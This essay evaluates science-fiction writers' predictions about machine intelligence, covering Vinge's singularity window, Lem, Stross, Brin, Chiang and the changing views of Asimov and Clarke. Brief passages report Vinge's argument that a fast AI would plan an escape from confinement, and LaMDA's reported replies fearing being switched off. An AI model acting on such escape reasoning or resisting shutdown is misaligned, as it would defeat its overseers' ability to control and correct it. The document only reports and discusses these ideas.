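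Under Clarke's First Law, an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The law doesn't apply to Heinlein's negative list, because Heinlein conceded that the things on it were possible and denied only that they would happen by 2000. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took a position somewhere in between. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket accurate enough to hit a city was impossible "for many years". Clarke described the official attitude that Bush represented as the greatest failure of nerve in history. The Soviet Union first flew a rocket of that range in August 1957. Whether twelve years counts as "many" is open to argument, but Bush's claim was one that later events could test.

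Negative forecasts deserve limited credit, since most inventions anyone can name will not appear by any given year. Predicting no time travel by 2000 took no skill, but predicting no manlike robots took some for a science-fiction writer in 1950, the year Asimov published *I, Robot*, in which a family has a robot nursemaid in 1998. The robot forecast also went against the principle Heinlein stated at the top of his list, that cautious predictions were sure to be wrong, though the cautious predictions on the list turned out to be almost entirely right.

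Clarke never acknowledged the difficulty of predicting dates in print as plainly as the evidence allowed. In 1999 he wrote that the enthusiasts' old predictions made embarrassing reading, but he did not mention his own forecast of ultraintelligent machines by 2001, which was then two years away.

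## Lem, Vinge and later writers

Clarke changed his predicted date for superior machine intelligence several times. Stanislaw Lem never gave a date. Vernor Vinge gave one in 1993 and kept to it for as long as he discussed the subject. Three younger writers, Charles Stross, David Brin and Ted Chiang, made narrower claims, and there is already evidence on most of them.

### Lem and the flood of information

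Lem came to machine intelligence through a worry about the growth of science. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he argued that knowledge was growing exponentially and that the number of scientists had to grow with it, although the supply of people is limited. He called this the "megabit bomb". He thought a civilisation would eventually have more information than its scientists could handle, and would have to automate part of their work or abandon some fields.

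One of Lem's remedies was an intelligence amplifier, an idea he took from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Ashby had argued in 1956 that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. A machine that selected better than its designer would therefore amplify the designer's intelligence, much as an engine amplifies muscle power. Lem thought such a machine could be a "black box" that its builders used without understanding how it worked, just as people walk and talk without knowing how their brains do it.

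Lem worried that a government might come to depend on a machine whose advice was usually good but whose reasoning nobody could follow, so nobody would notice when the advice did harm. He did not expect such machines to rebel.

Lem presented all this as possibility and gave no dates, so little of it can be scored. But he was right that people could build a black box, a machine that does things they cannot explain. In the early 1980s Asimov still thought he could not program a computer to write because he could not say how he wrote. Lem had recognised almost twenty years earlier that this obstacle could be overcome. The amplifier now partly exists, since language models do a good deal of research work, but their judgement lags behind.

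Lem returned to *Summa* in his 1991 essay "Thirty Years Later", mostly to defend a different idea, "phantomatics", which meant artificial experience that a person cannot tell from the real thing. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski had reviewed the book harshly, and Lem could now point out that phantomatics existed in primitive form as virtual reality. In essays collected in *The Secret of the Chinese Room* (1996) and *The Megabit Bomb* (1999), he complained that computers and the internet passed information along without understanding any of it, but he did not withdraw his view that machine intelligence was possible.

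By the late 1990s, Lem thought the flood of information had arrived without the intelligence to deal with it, which was a fair judgement at the time. Today a language model can summarise a hundred papers in a few minutes, with some mistakes, but people also use these models to write more papers.

### Vinge's window

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the key passage in its entry *Singularity*. It begins "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own". Once this happened, Vinge wrote, the world would pass beyond human understanding. He added that a novelist who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

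Vinge gave no date in that passage beyond "soon". Ten years later, at a NASA symposium, he was much more definite. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. But the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making this kind of claim for thirty years. So that his own deadline could not keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

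Vinge based the window on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He expected the software to arrive only after hardware had matched the brain, and after some false starts. If anyone built a machine equal to a person, he expected a superior one to follow soon and start the chain reaction that I. J. Good had described in 1965. He added that people could not foresee anything beyond it, any more than an animal could have foreseen human history.

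Vinge never moved the end of his forecast window, 2030. In notes added in 2003 and printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he called the forecast still reasonable. In an interview from about 2007, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he joked that he would certainly stand by the part about nothing happening before 2005. He told McCauley in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009) that things were on track. He repeated the dates to AI researchers in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010), and told Ottinger in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011) that he would be surprised if the singularity hadn't happened by 2030. He died on 20 March 2024, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

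Vinge kept 2030 as his end date, so the longest wait he allowed for fell from 37 years in 1993 to 19 in 2011. The only evidence that he moved the start date later is second-hand. TTE's *2020 után lesz okosabb a gép nálunk*, a Hungarian article based on an interview he gave at 62, reports him as saying that the event could come at any moment after 2020.

In 2009 Vinge told McCauley that he would amend the forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war, so a world war in 2029 would cancel the forecast rather than refute it. Forecasters who add conditions late are usually trying to rescue their forecasts, but Vinge added his 21 years before the deadline, and it has made no difference so far.

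### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways to get there in 1993:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind;
- people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman;
- biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge called the routes that start from people and their networks intelligence amplification, and thought they were very probably easier than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on human minds should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one.

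This looks wrong so far. Brain implants have helped some paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech, but they have not made anyone cleverer. Portable computers, another of his suggested projects, arrived on schedule and changed daily life, but they did not make their users superhuman. He also proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs then improved so much that the human partner now adds almost nothing.

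Vinge also misjudged which route to the singularity was ahead. In 2009 he thought pure AI had been "in eclipse", though he told McCauley that the supercomputers of the next decade might bring surprises. By 2010 he had added a route he called Digital Gaia, in which tiny networked sensors and processors fill every object. He thought it was a "clearcut, credible" way to reach the singularity. In 2012 a deep-learning network won the image-recognition contest, and pure AI has led ever since.

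The mistake did little harm to his main forecast, which needed only one of the routes to succeed. He considered the number of routes one of the strongest arguments for the singularity. Four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030, would give a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one succeeds. His routes were not independent, however. In 1993 three of the four depended on better computer hardware, and ten years later he conceded that the biological one did too, indirectly. All four would therefore have failed if the hardware had stalled.

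### The signs he expected

Vinge described signs that should appear before the event he forecast, so his forecast is easier to track than Clarke's one-word entries. The table combines his signs from 1993 with two trends he added in 2003, which he considered the most important to watch.

| Sign | Given in | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware passes the brain's power before machines think | 1993 | Correct so far, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
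| Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work | 1993 | Correct for many tasks, seldom for whole jobs |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993 | Not so far |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Plausible, but nobody has a good measure |
| Progress with large software projects | 2003 | Ambiguous; models write much working code, but large projects still fail |
| Progress in applying biological ideas to huge parallel systems | 2003 | Correct; neural networks on thousands of processors |
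| The breakthrough surprises even the researchers | 1993 | Not due |

The second trend from 2003 is Vinge's best forecast. Neural networks were out of fashion that year. He wrote that in a world without a singularity, nobody would have mastered the biological models that might allow the "teaching" of machines. Engineers have since mastered one such model, the neural network, at least well enough to use it, and they now make every leading AI model by teaching it from examples.

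Vinge also set fiction in the years before his predicted singularity. He regarded the novella *True Names* (1981) as implicitly set in 2014, and Education Futures' *The Singularity and Schools* reports that he attributed its good fit with real technology largely to luck. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set around 2025, when people wear their computers and see images laid over the world through contact lenses. In 2025 most people still looked at phones instead. The novel also features a huge project to digitise books, which Lemire (2015) thought too pessimistic because Google planned to have scanned most published books by 2020. His correction proved less accurate than the novel, as Google put its total in 2019 at about 40 million books, less than a third of its own estimate of all the books in existence.

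### What could stop it

Vinge took the opposite case seriously, and he developed it more carefully than most of his critics did.

In 1993 the main uncertainty in Vinge's forecast was how much computing power the brain has. At a workshop the previous year, some researchers thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. Closing a gap of a thousand takes about ten doublings, so at one doubling every eighteen months to two years, hardware would match the brain between 2007 and 2012, within the period Vinge forecast. A gap of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which would last until somewhere between 2042 and 2058. Vinge thought that in this case hardware performance might level off first, because people would no longer be able to design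 the chips.

By 2003 he considered software the stronger objection. Perhaps nobody would ever organise all that hardware into a mind. He proposed a half-serious law to go with it:

greatest possible effectiveness of software = constant × log(effectiveness of hardware)

Under this law, every tenfold improvement in hardware brings the same fixed gain, so progress soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Language models turned out to follow a similar law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink by a roughly constant fraction each time the computing used to train it grows tenfold. Vinge had offered the law as a reason why the singularity might not happen, but AI companies saw their version as a reason to buy more computers, because the gains were predictable, though expensive.

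Vinge described how the failure could unfold in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007), the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", ever larger software projects collapse, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Because no one can exploit faster chips, buyers stop wanting them and manufacturers stop making them, although physics would still allow it. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no program can use properly, and in 2040 elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

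Little of this has happened. Companies in 2026 want all the AI chips that manufacturers can make, and language models can use enormous stores of text that earlier programs could not. Vinge had told Reason magazine that most thoughtful scepticism concerned the software problem, though he thought disasters, especially nuclear war, were the likelier obstacle. The sceptics' argument about software is considerably weaker now than it was then.

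Vinge thought laws would not stop the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Every advance in automation gives an advantage in business or war, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He rejected Asimov's solution of built-in rules for the same reason. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, he argued, and competition would favour machines without them. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would have ten years to plan its escape in about five minutes of their time.

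### Why the forecast is still open

Some people have already judged Vinge's prediction wrong. The *Vernor Vinge* entry on the anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists it as closed, because thirty years from 1993 ended in 2023. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* gives his date as 2023, or 2030 at the latest.

The earlier date comes from the abstract, where Vinge predicted that "the technological means" to create a superior intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then by far the most capable language model. A defender could claim that deep learning was the means and that the superior intelligence simply hadn't been built yet, and nobody could disprove this. Vinge wrote the window to avoid this kind of vagueness, so a fair judge should use the window's end date, the end of 2030.

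The threshold for superhuman intelligence is harder to settle. Vinge wrote in 2010 of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, success in one field such as mathematics is not enough, and the leading models still fall short on ordinary office tasks. In a reply to critics, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that continued progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. A further test, based on the second claim, is whether people can still understand that progress. At present people direct AI research and can follow most of what the machines contribute.

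Three developments by 2030 would strongly support Vinge's forecast. AI systems would choose research directions better than the best human teams, as well as carry out the research. Each generation of AI would arrive sooner than the last because the previous one had built it. Experts would rely on results that they could check but no longer understand. It would count against the forecast if the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a factor of nearly two, stayed at its current level. The forecast will have failed if people are still better at a fair range of mental work when 2031 begins. "I'd be surprised" gives no exact probability, but people who say it normally mean odds of at least four to one.

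Slow progress until then would be only weak evidence against Vinge's forecast, because he allowed for both a fast and a slow takeoff. In 2003 he defined a hard takeoff as one taking a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as one taking decades or more. In notes for a September 2005 talk at the conference Accelerating Change (Vinge 2005), he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and the soft one to years. In a 2008 essay, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible, partly because malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread across the internet very quickly. But a worm only copies itself, which is much easier than improving itself.

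Since 2022 the change has looked like a soft takeoff, with a somewhat better model every few months. On Vinge's terms, however, a hard takeoff could begin without warning, so his forecast could still come true as late as the last week of 2030.

### Stross and the machine nobody wants

Other science-fiction writers attacked the idea of the singularity early. In a 2004 talk, Bruce Sterling treated it partly as a real threat and partly as a fond fantasy that needed dismantling, according to the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004). The British writer Charles Stross is the more interesting critic because he had already written one of the best-known novels about the singularity. *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through the twenty-first century while thinking machines take the inner planets apart for raw material. Vinge included the novel in his list of soft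 takeoffs.

In June 2011 Stross published a blog post called "Three arguments against the singularity". He argued first that superhuman AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which is unlikely because hardly anyone has a use for it. Human intelligence evolved to keep a primate alive, he wrote, while customers want a machine that understands what they need and doesn't get bored, sulk or have plans of its own. Switching off a machine with a human mind might also be murder. His other two arguments concerned copying human minds into computers and the idea that we live in a simulation. He admitted that he could not prove any of these things impossible.

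Stross changed his emphasis more than his forecast, since he had never offered *Accelerando* as what he expected. In notes on the novel in 2013, he pointed out that most of humanity dies in it, despite its cheerful tone.

Today's commercial assistants closely match what he said customers would want, since companies train them to be helpful and to put the user's aims first. He was wrong about demand, because several of the largest AI companies openly say they aim to build human-level AI or better. His argument also assumes that machines must become like us before they can surpass us. The uneven abilities of today's models suggest that machines can surpass us in one area while lagging in another, without first reaching a human-equivalent stage.

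Stross has since turned to the people who believe in the singularity. At a hackers' congress in December 2017, he described corporations as slow artificial intelligences that already pursue their own goals. In *Scientific American* in December 2023, he told technology billionaires to stop trying to turn the science fiction they grew up on into reality. Neither piece makes a dated prediction, so the 2011 post remains his main checkable statement. Its central claim, that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, has not yet failed by this report's scoring definition, though it looks weaker than it did in 2011.

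### Brin and the sympathetic machine

David Brin, an American novelist with a doctorate in space science, says he told audiences around 2017, including one at an IBM event, that the first "robotic empathy crisis" would come within about five years. He predicted that a program would claim to have feelings and plead for its rights, and that part of the public would side with it even after experts explained that it was not conscious.

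On 11 June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In transcripts he released, the model's replies described a deep fear of being switched off and compared being switched off to death. Google said its specialists had looked into his claims and the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

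Brin claimed the LaMDA story as a successful forecast, and the timing was very good. The story broke months before ChatGPT made such conversations ordinary. But his exact words matter, because forecasters tend to remember the version of a prediction that fits. This one is quoted with a deadline of either three to five years or five years. Counted strictly from early 2017, the shorter deadline would have passed just before the story broke. A bigger problem is that Brin predicted a "crisis". LaMDA convinced one engineer and filled the news for a few weeks, but most commentators thought he was mistaken, and no public movement formed to free the model. On balance, Brin was right about how the machine would behave and how experts would respond, but early in his forecast of the public's reaction.

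Something closer to the crisis he predicted came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a notably warm manner. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some wrote as if they had lost a friend, but most just wanted their companion back, and few demanded rights for it.

Brin has shifted his focus from sympathy to control. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, he proposed giving AI systems individual, registered identities so that they could compete and expose one another's misdeeds. He thought this more promising than hoping any one of them would behave.

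### Chiang's three essays

Ted Chiang, an American writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, published three sceptical essays in the *New Yorker*. He gave few dates, but several of his claims are specific enough to test.

The first, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (March 2021), argues against the intelligence explosion. Chiang's best example is the compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. A good compiler produces instructions that run fast. If you use it to compile its own code, you get a compiler that works faster but translates every program exactly as before. Compiling it again brings no further gain, and improving it more requires someone to have a new idea. Chiang granted that humanity as a whole improves its own abilities, through writing, mathematics and many people building on one another's work, but he denied that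 a single mind could do the same by itself.

A result from May 2025 fits the compiler example. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had sped up one component of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The system had made its own underlying model faster to train, but the gain was small and could not simply be repeated.

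The evidence from 2026 fits Chiang's argument less well. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic reflects more than one lucky optimisation. Chiang could reply that Anthropic is a company full of people with many computers, which matches his picture of a civilisation improving its tools. That reply works as long as people supply the important ideas. The claim in his title still holds, since no AI system has produced a better successor without human researchers, but by a smaller margin than in 2021.

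The second essay, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" (February 2023), compares a language model to a compressed image. Compression discards detail and fills the gaps with plausible guesses, and Chiang thought that language models' fabrications arose in the same way. As evidence, he noted that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could add two-digit numbers but did badly with five-digit ones. The web contains few worked examples of any particular long sum, and the model had evidently not learned to carry the one.

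Chiang's account of what such models can do was soon out of date. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal standard that cannot be reached by remembering sums. His account of what happens inside the models was half right. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. Contrary to what Chiang supposed, the model had learned a general method, but it was not the school method of carrying the one, which the model described when asked how it had done the sum.

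In the same essay, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by language models out of the training material for GPT-4. OpenAI has published too little about that material for anyone to check this prediction. Chiang also named the evidence that would change his mind. If a model's text became good enough to train new models, he wrote, that should give people confidence in its quality. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a set of smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large model R1, and they reasoned much better as a result. Other companies now do this routinely. Whether or not the method counts as a major breakthrough, the models have met Chiang's standard. He deserves credit for setting it in advance, as Heinlein does for ruling out chess machines.

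In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (August 2024), Chiang defined art loosely as the result of many choices. A writer makes roughly ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program fills in the rest with an average of other people's choices. He accepted that some people make real choices when using AI programs, such as the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the twenty or so that he exhibited.

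Readers in the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon preferred passages from specially trained models to those of expert writers. This shows that machines can write prose people like, but a reader survey cannot settle Chiang's claim, which is about where the choices come from. He held to it in an interview with the *Los Angeles Review of Books* early in 2025, where he still saw no understanding behind the models' sentences.

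In the art essay, Chiang borrowed the AI researcher François Chollet's distinction between skill, which is how well you do a task, and intelligence, which is how efficiently you learn new skills. His claim that machines are poor learners by that standard can be measured, and it has held up well. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by about age twelve, while developers train a leading language model on more than ten trillion, a hundred thousand times as many.

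## Why Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein changed their forecasts

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein rarely explained why they changed what they said about machines, but they left letters, memoirs and, in Clarke's case, a working diary. These can show whether a suggested cause came before the change and whether the writer ever mentioned it. The best-supported cause is Clarke's reading of the mathematician I. J. Good, which probably accounts for much of the eighty-year jump in his date for superior machines. The least-supported is the failure of machine translation, one of two reasons Hayadan's editors gave for Asimov's supposed change of mind.

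### Tubes and chips

Asimov's first story about Multivac, "Question", appeared in March 1955 in *Computers and Automation*, the trade magazine that had printed his "Robots I Have Known" the year before. Ptak (2011) describes a two-page piece between an advertisement for UNIVAC and an article on computers and weather prediction. Multivac is a larger version of the room-sized computers that the magazine's readers worked with. It has a billion tubes and two billion relays, and technicians can sit down inside it with a cup of coffee.

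Asimov clearly took his picture of a computer from hardware. Shrinking components were also part of his argument in "Our Intelligent Tools" and of Clarke's in *Profiles of the Future*, so better hardware is a documented reason for both men's confidence.

But hardware can't explain why either of them later became more doubtful. Chips kept improving as their doubts grew, so if hardware had driven their forecasts, both men should have become more confident.

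### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In 1964, the year Asimov watched IBM's computer translate Russian at the World's Fair, the American agencies that funded machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, was to find out whether the research was worth the money. It reported in November 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much, and it saw no prospect of a useful system soon. The agencies cut most of their funding, and American research on machine translation took more than a decade to recover.

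Asimov's confident essay about computers almost certainly dates from 1977, so he was at his boldest a decade after the bad news about machine translation. Hayadan dates that essay to about 1967 and the other to about 1982, which would have left time for the disappointment to sink in between them.

The later essay gives no clear evidence that ALPAC changed Asimov's forecast either. Hayadan's editors say only that the disappointment "probably" shows between the lines, and Asimov never mentions translation. In the closest passage, he expects a computer that knows every dictionary and every rule of grammar to write quite well. Someone persuaded by ALPAC would have doubted this, since the translation programs had been given dictionaries and rules and still wrote badly.

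Clarke's case also counts against the theory. Pierce was a friend of his and wrote science fiction as J. J. Coupling, so Clarke could easily have heard how badly machine translation was going. Clarke published "The Mind of the Machine" two years after the report, and about two years later he gave the earliest date he forecast for ultraintelligent machines.

### Asimov's word processor

The other half of Hayadan's explanation is the personal computer, which fits the timing better. Asimov got his first one in May 1981, between the two essays. According to Mental Floss' *Isaac Asimov, Radio Shack Pitchman*, Radio Shack lent him a TRS-80 Model II to write about word processing for *Byte* magazine. He wrote in his diary that he would never learn to use it, and the boxes stayed shut for a week until an employee came to set up the machine and teach him.

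Asimov complained in a letter of 25 June 1981 that his word processor slowed him down. He supposed it might help in time, but his brain still had to make everything up and arrange the words. He called it "only a tool and the same philosophically as a pencil." The letter appears in *Yours, Isaac Asimov*, a selection edited by his brother Stanley.

This is the closest Asimov comes to supporting Hayadan. The doubtful essay also says that the personal computer will remain a tool, and he probably wrote it within a year or so of the letter. After a month with a machine that handled every part of writing except composing the text, Asimov may well have started to think harder about what composing involves.

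He never said that it changed his mind, though, and he had talked about computers in much the same way before he owned one. Asimov used the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to sum up the coming age of computers in a lecture of October 1974. It means that a computer given wrong data will produce wrong answers, and he used it again in the essay on personal computers. The dated statements do not form a simple sequence from confidence to doubt:

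| Date | Occasion | What Asimov said |
|---|---|---|
| October 1974 | Lecture, broadcast on public radio | "Garbage in, garbage out" |
| October 1976 | Interview at Brockport | Machines intelligent enough to replace us should do so |
| 1977 | "Our Intelligent Tools" | Computers could equal and then surpass us |
| June 1981 | Letter | A word processor is only a tool |
| About 1982 | "Reflections on Personal Computers" | Computers won't match the brain in the foreseeable future |
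| 1983 | NASA lecture | Either view, depending on mood |
| October 1984 | Letter | Computers will never replace us |

In the last of these letters, Asimov returned to his argument that he could not program a computer to write his stories because he didn't know how he wrote them himself. That reason has nothing to do with personal computers or translation. It was also just as true in 1977, so it doesn't explain why he began to stress it when he did.

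In June 1984 Asimov wrote that his word processor had not affected his style or research, and could not affect his productivity, because the speed of his thinking had long been the limit. But the historian of word processing who wrote in The Paris Review counts him among the writers for whom the computer's arrival was of "seismic importance". Both can be right. Asimov wrote about his word processor repeatedly and gave it a chapter of his memoirs, so it clearly mattered to his working life, but that doesn't mean it changed how he thought about minds.

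Money may also have encouraged Asimov to call computers harmless tools in public, but he already thought of them as tools. By the end of 1981 he had agreed to endorse Radio Shack's products, and his face appeared in catalogues that went to more than 30 million people. The endorsement gave him a reason to reassure nervous customers. However, he had called the word processor a tool in a letter that June, when the machine was only on loan and he had not yet signed the contract.

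I think the personal computer may have prompted Asimov's later emphasis, but nothing he wrote comes close to saying that it changed his mind.

### Clarke's use of Good and Minsky

Clarke's 1962 chart gave 2080 as the date for machines that surpass us, but his Caltech article of about 1970 changed it to "probably" 2001. In 1965, Good had published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", in which he thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Clarke's later forecast is nearly the same as Good's, with a similar degree of confidence, and it uses Good's word "ultraintelligent".

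In his Playboy essay, Clarke introduced Good as a scientist who had given the matter much thought, and quoted his remark that building such a machine would be playing with fire. The timing is also consistent with Good having influenced Clarke. The quotation does not establish that Good changed Clarke's mind, but nothing else about the three writers' changes is as well documented.

Clarke was selective in using what researchers told him. The same essay quotes Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who said that even among people who believed computers could think, hardly anyone outside "a rabid fringe" held that they were already doing so. Clarke answered that the fringe would be right in the long run. He also quoted a longer passage in which Marvin Minsky said that intellectually superior machines would change everything people do, but that it was hard to tell how close the threshold was. Clarke could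 have taken his dates from the most cautious of the three, or given no date, but he chose the estimate that was both definite and soon.

Good's paper can't be the whole explanation, because Clarke had already told *Horizon* in September 1964 that computers would start to think in another generation. By then he had been working with Kubrick for five months. Clarke's *The Lost Worlds of 2001* includes extracts from the log he kept at the time and abandoned chapters of the novel, which show how much the computer changed.

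On 20 June 1964 Clarke noted that he had started on "the robot sequence". Socrates, the robot in the early chapters, can move about. It misunderstands about 2 per cent of what people say to it, or 5 per cent if its designer, Bruno Forster, has a pipe in his mouth. It asks Forster what life is because someone in the laboratory has programmed it to, as a joke. Forster is sure that robots will one day ask such questions unprompted, and that a little later other robots will answer them. In August Kubrick suggested making the computer female and calling it Athena. Clarke later wrote that HAL "lost mobility but gained enormously in intelligence" as the work went on.

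Clarke said the film had to be bold to survive several years of real space flights without looking ridiculous. He and Kubrick "had to outguess the future", and one way to do that was to get so far ahead that events could not catch up. They could not go too far, because they needed an audience of about a hundred million. That was a reason to put a very clever computer on screen, but Clarke didn't say it affected what he expected to happen. Even so, four years of making HAL believable for 2001 may well have made a thinking machine by that date seem less strange to him. Kubrick chose the title in April 1965, which also gave Clarke a convenient year for his predictions.

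### Asimov and the researchers

Evidence that researchers influenced Asimov is harder to find. Discover lists him first among those whom Minsky influenced, but gives no example. The two men knew each other, and Asimov wrote in his autobiography that Minsky was one of only two people he had met who were more intelligent than himself. But in June 1978, a year after his boldest essay, Asimov told a correspondent that his knowledge of the technical details of computers and robots was "virtually nil".

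There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robots, credited Asimov's stories with starting his interest in them. In *Turing Option*, his notes and unused chapters for a novel he wrote with Harry Harrison, Minsky (1992) planned another book and thought its only possible title was Asimov's word "robopsychology". Minsky and Harrison had wanted to show Asimov their drafts, because they were dealing with his old problem of how to keep a robot from going insane, but Asimov was too ill.

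Still, the general mood among AI researchers may have influenced Asimov. American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky as saying in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. In between, programs had failed to understand simple children's stories as well as a four-year-old does. Asimov moved from confidence to doubt between 1977 and about 1982, which matches the timing of this change in mood much better than that of the ALPAC report.

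The same article has Minsky joking in 1967 that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets, and Asimov suggested in "Our Intelligent Tools" that they might keep a few of us as pets. The similarity is a small hint of a connection, but Asimov could have got the idea from Minsky, got it from someone else, or thought of it himself. He never cited the researchers' troubles as a reason for his doubts, so their retreat is only a plausible cause.

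### John W. Campbell

John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, later called *Analog*, from 1937 until his death in 1971, and he influenced Asimov's and Heinlein's early stories more than anyone else did. Asimov always said that Campbell formulated the Three Laws of Robotics in a conversation on 23 December 1940, while Campbell said that he had only picked them out of Asimov's stories. Asimov kept the laws after Campbell no longer controlled where he published, and in 1990 he still predicted that manufacturers would build in something like them. The part of his forecast that changed least therefore goes back to the 1940 conversation.

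Campbell's death may have freed Asimov to say that machines should replace us. Campbell disliked stories in which aliens got the better of humans, and Asimov said this was why he left aliens out of his galactic empire. Three years after Campbell died, Asimov published "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the story in which robots get round the laws, and two years after that he gave the Brockport interview.

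The timing fits the explanation that Campbell had discouraged Asimov from writing stories in which machines win, but the other evidence does not. Campbell evidently didn't mind such stories. In 1950 he bought Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which the Machines quietly run the world, and three years earlier he had published Jack Williamson's story of robots that take away people's freedom in order to protect them. The publishing record also supports Asimov's own account that he wrote the later story for *Final Stage* (1974), an anthology that commissioned an "ultimate" story on each of the genre's main themes.

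Much of *Grumbles from the Grave* (1989), which Heinlein's widow Virginia edited, consists of his letters to Campbell and to his agent, mostly about sales, cuts and quarrels with editors. The letters are good evidence of why his stories took the form they did, but Campbell was not involved in the predictions, which Heinlein sold to *Galaxy*, a rival magazine.

Heinlein's view of thinking machines hardly changed, so the only thing to explain is why he ruled out chess programs in 1965. A likely reason is that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1965, anyone who said that manlike machines were a long way off could expect people to raise chess as an objection. Heinlein didn't mention Simon and Newell, so this too is a guess.

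### Magazines and audiences

Asimov and Clarke seem to have told audiences what they wanted to hear only some of the time. Asimov reassured people who were thinking of buying a computer, and gave his NASA audience a friendly ending. But "Our Intelligent Tools", in which he wonders whether computers will let us die out, was apparently a column for American Airlines' in-flight magazine, *American Way*, and passengers probably didn't want to read about human extinction. He made his flattest denial that computers would replace us in a private letter. Clarke was more definite about dates in his article for Caltech's magazine, whose readers included many scientists and engineers, than in his essay for *Playboy*.

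The form of a column may have mattered more than its readers. Asimov mentioned at Brockport that he had just written two articles on genetic engineering for *American Way*. The first described the good it might do, and the second described the possible harm and suggested moving dangerous experiments to laboratories in orbit. The contrast doesn't suggest that he changed his mind between issues, because each short column had room for only one side of the question. "Our Intelligent Tools" ends with an instruction to think about it, a usual ending for a column meant to provoke. This supports the view that Asimov's two essays on computers give two sides of what he thought, although he may also have changed his mind somewhat in the five years between them.

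Isaac Asimov may also have tailored his letters to their recipients, but his brother Stanley, who cut them into extracts, usually left out who they were written to. When Isaac wrote in October 1984 that computers would never replace us, he may have been comforting a worried fan.

Publishers also determined when readers learned that an author had changed his mind. Heinlein and Clarke revisited their predictions when a new book or edition was due, so the date of a revised text is only the latest possible date for the change. Clarke, for example, could have abandoned his 2080 forecast within months of publishing it.

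### What Minsky remembered

Most accounts of Minsky's part in *2001* come from Minsky himself, several decades later. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in January 2011, he recalled that Kubrick first came to see him about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring laboratories to find out whether computers could draw much of the film. He decided that animators were better, and artists drew the flickering displays by hand. But Kubrick had also become interested in artificial intelligence, and he invited Minsky to the studio.

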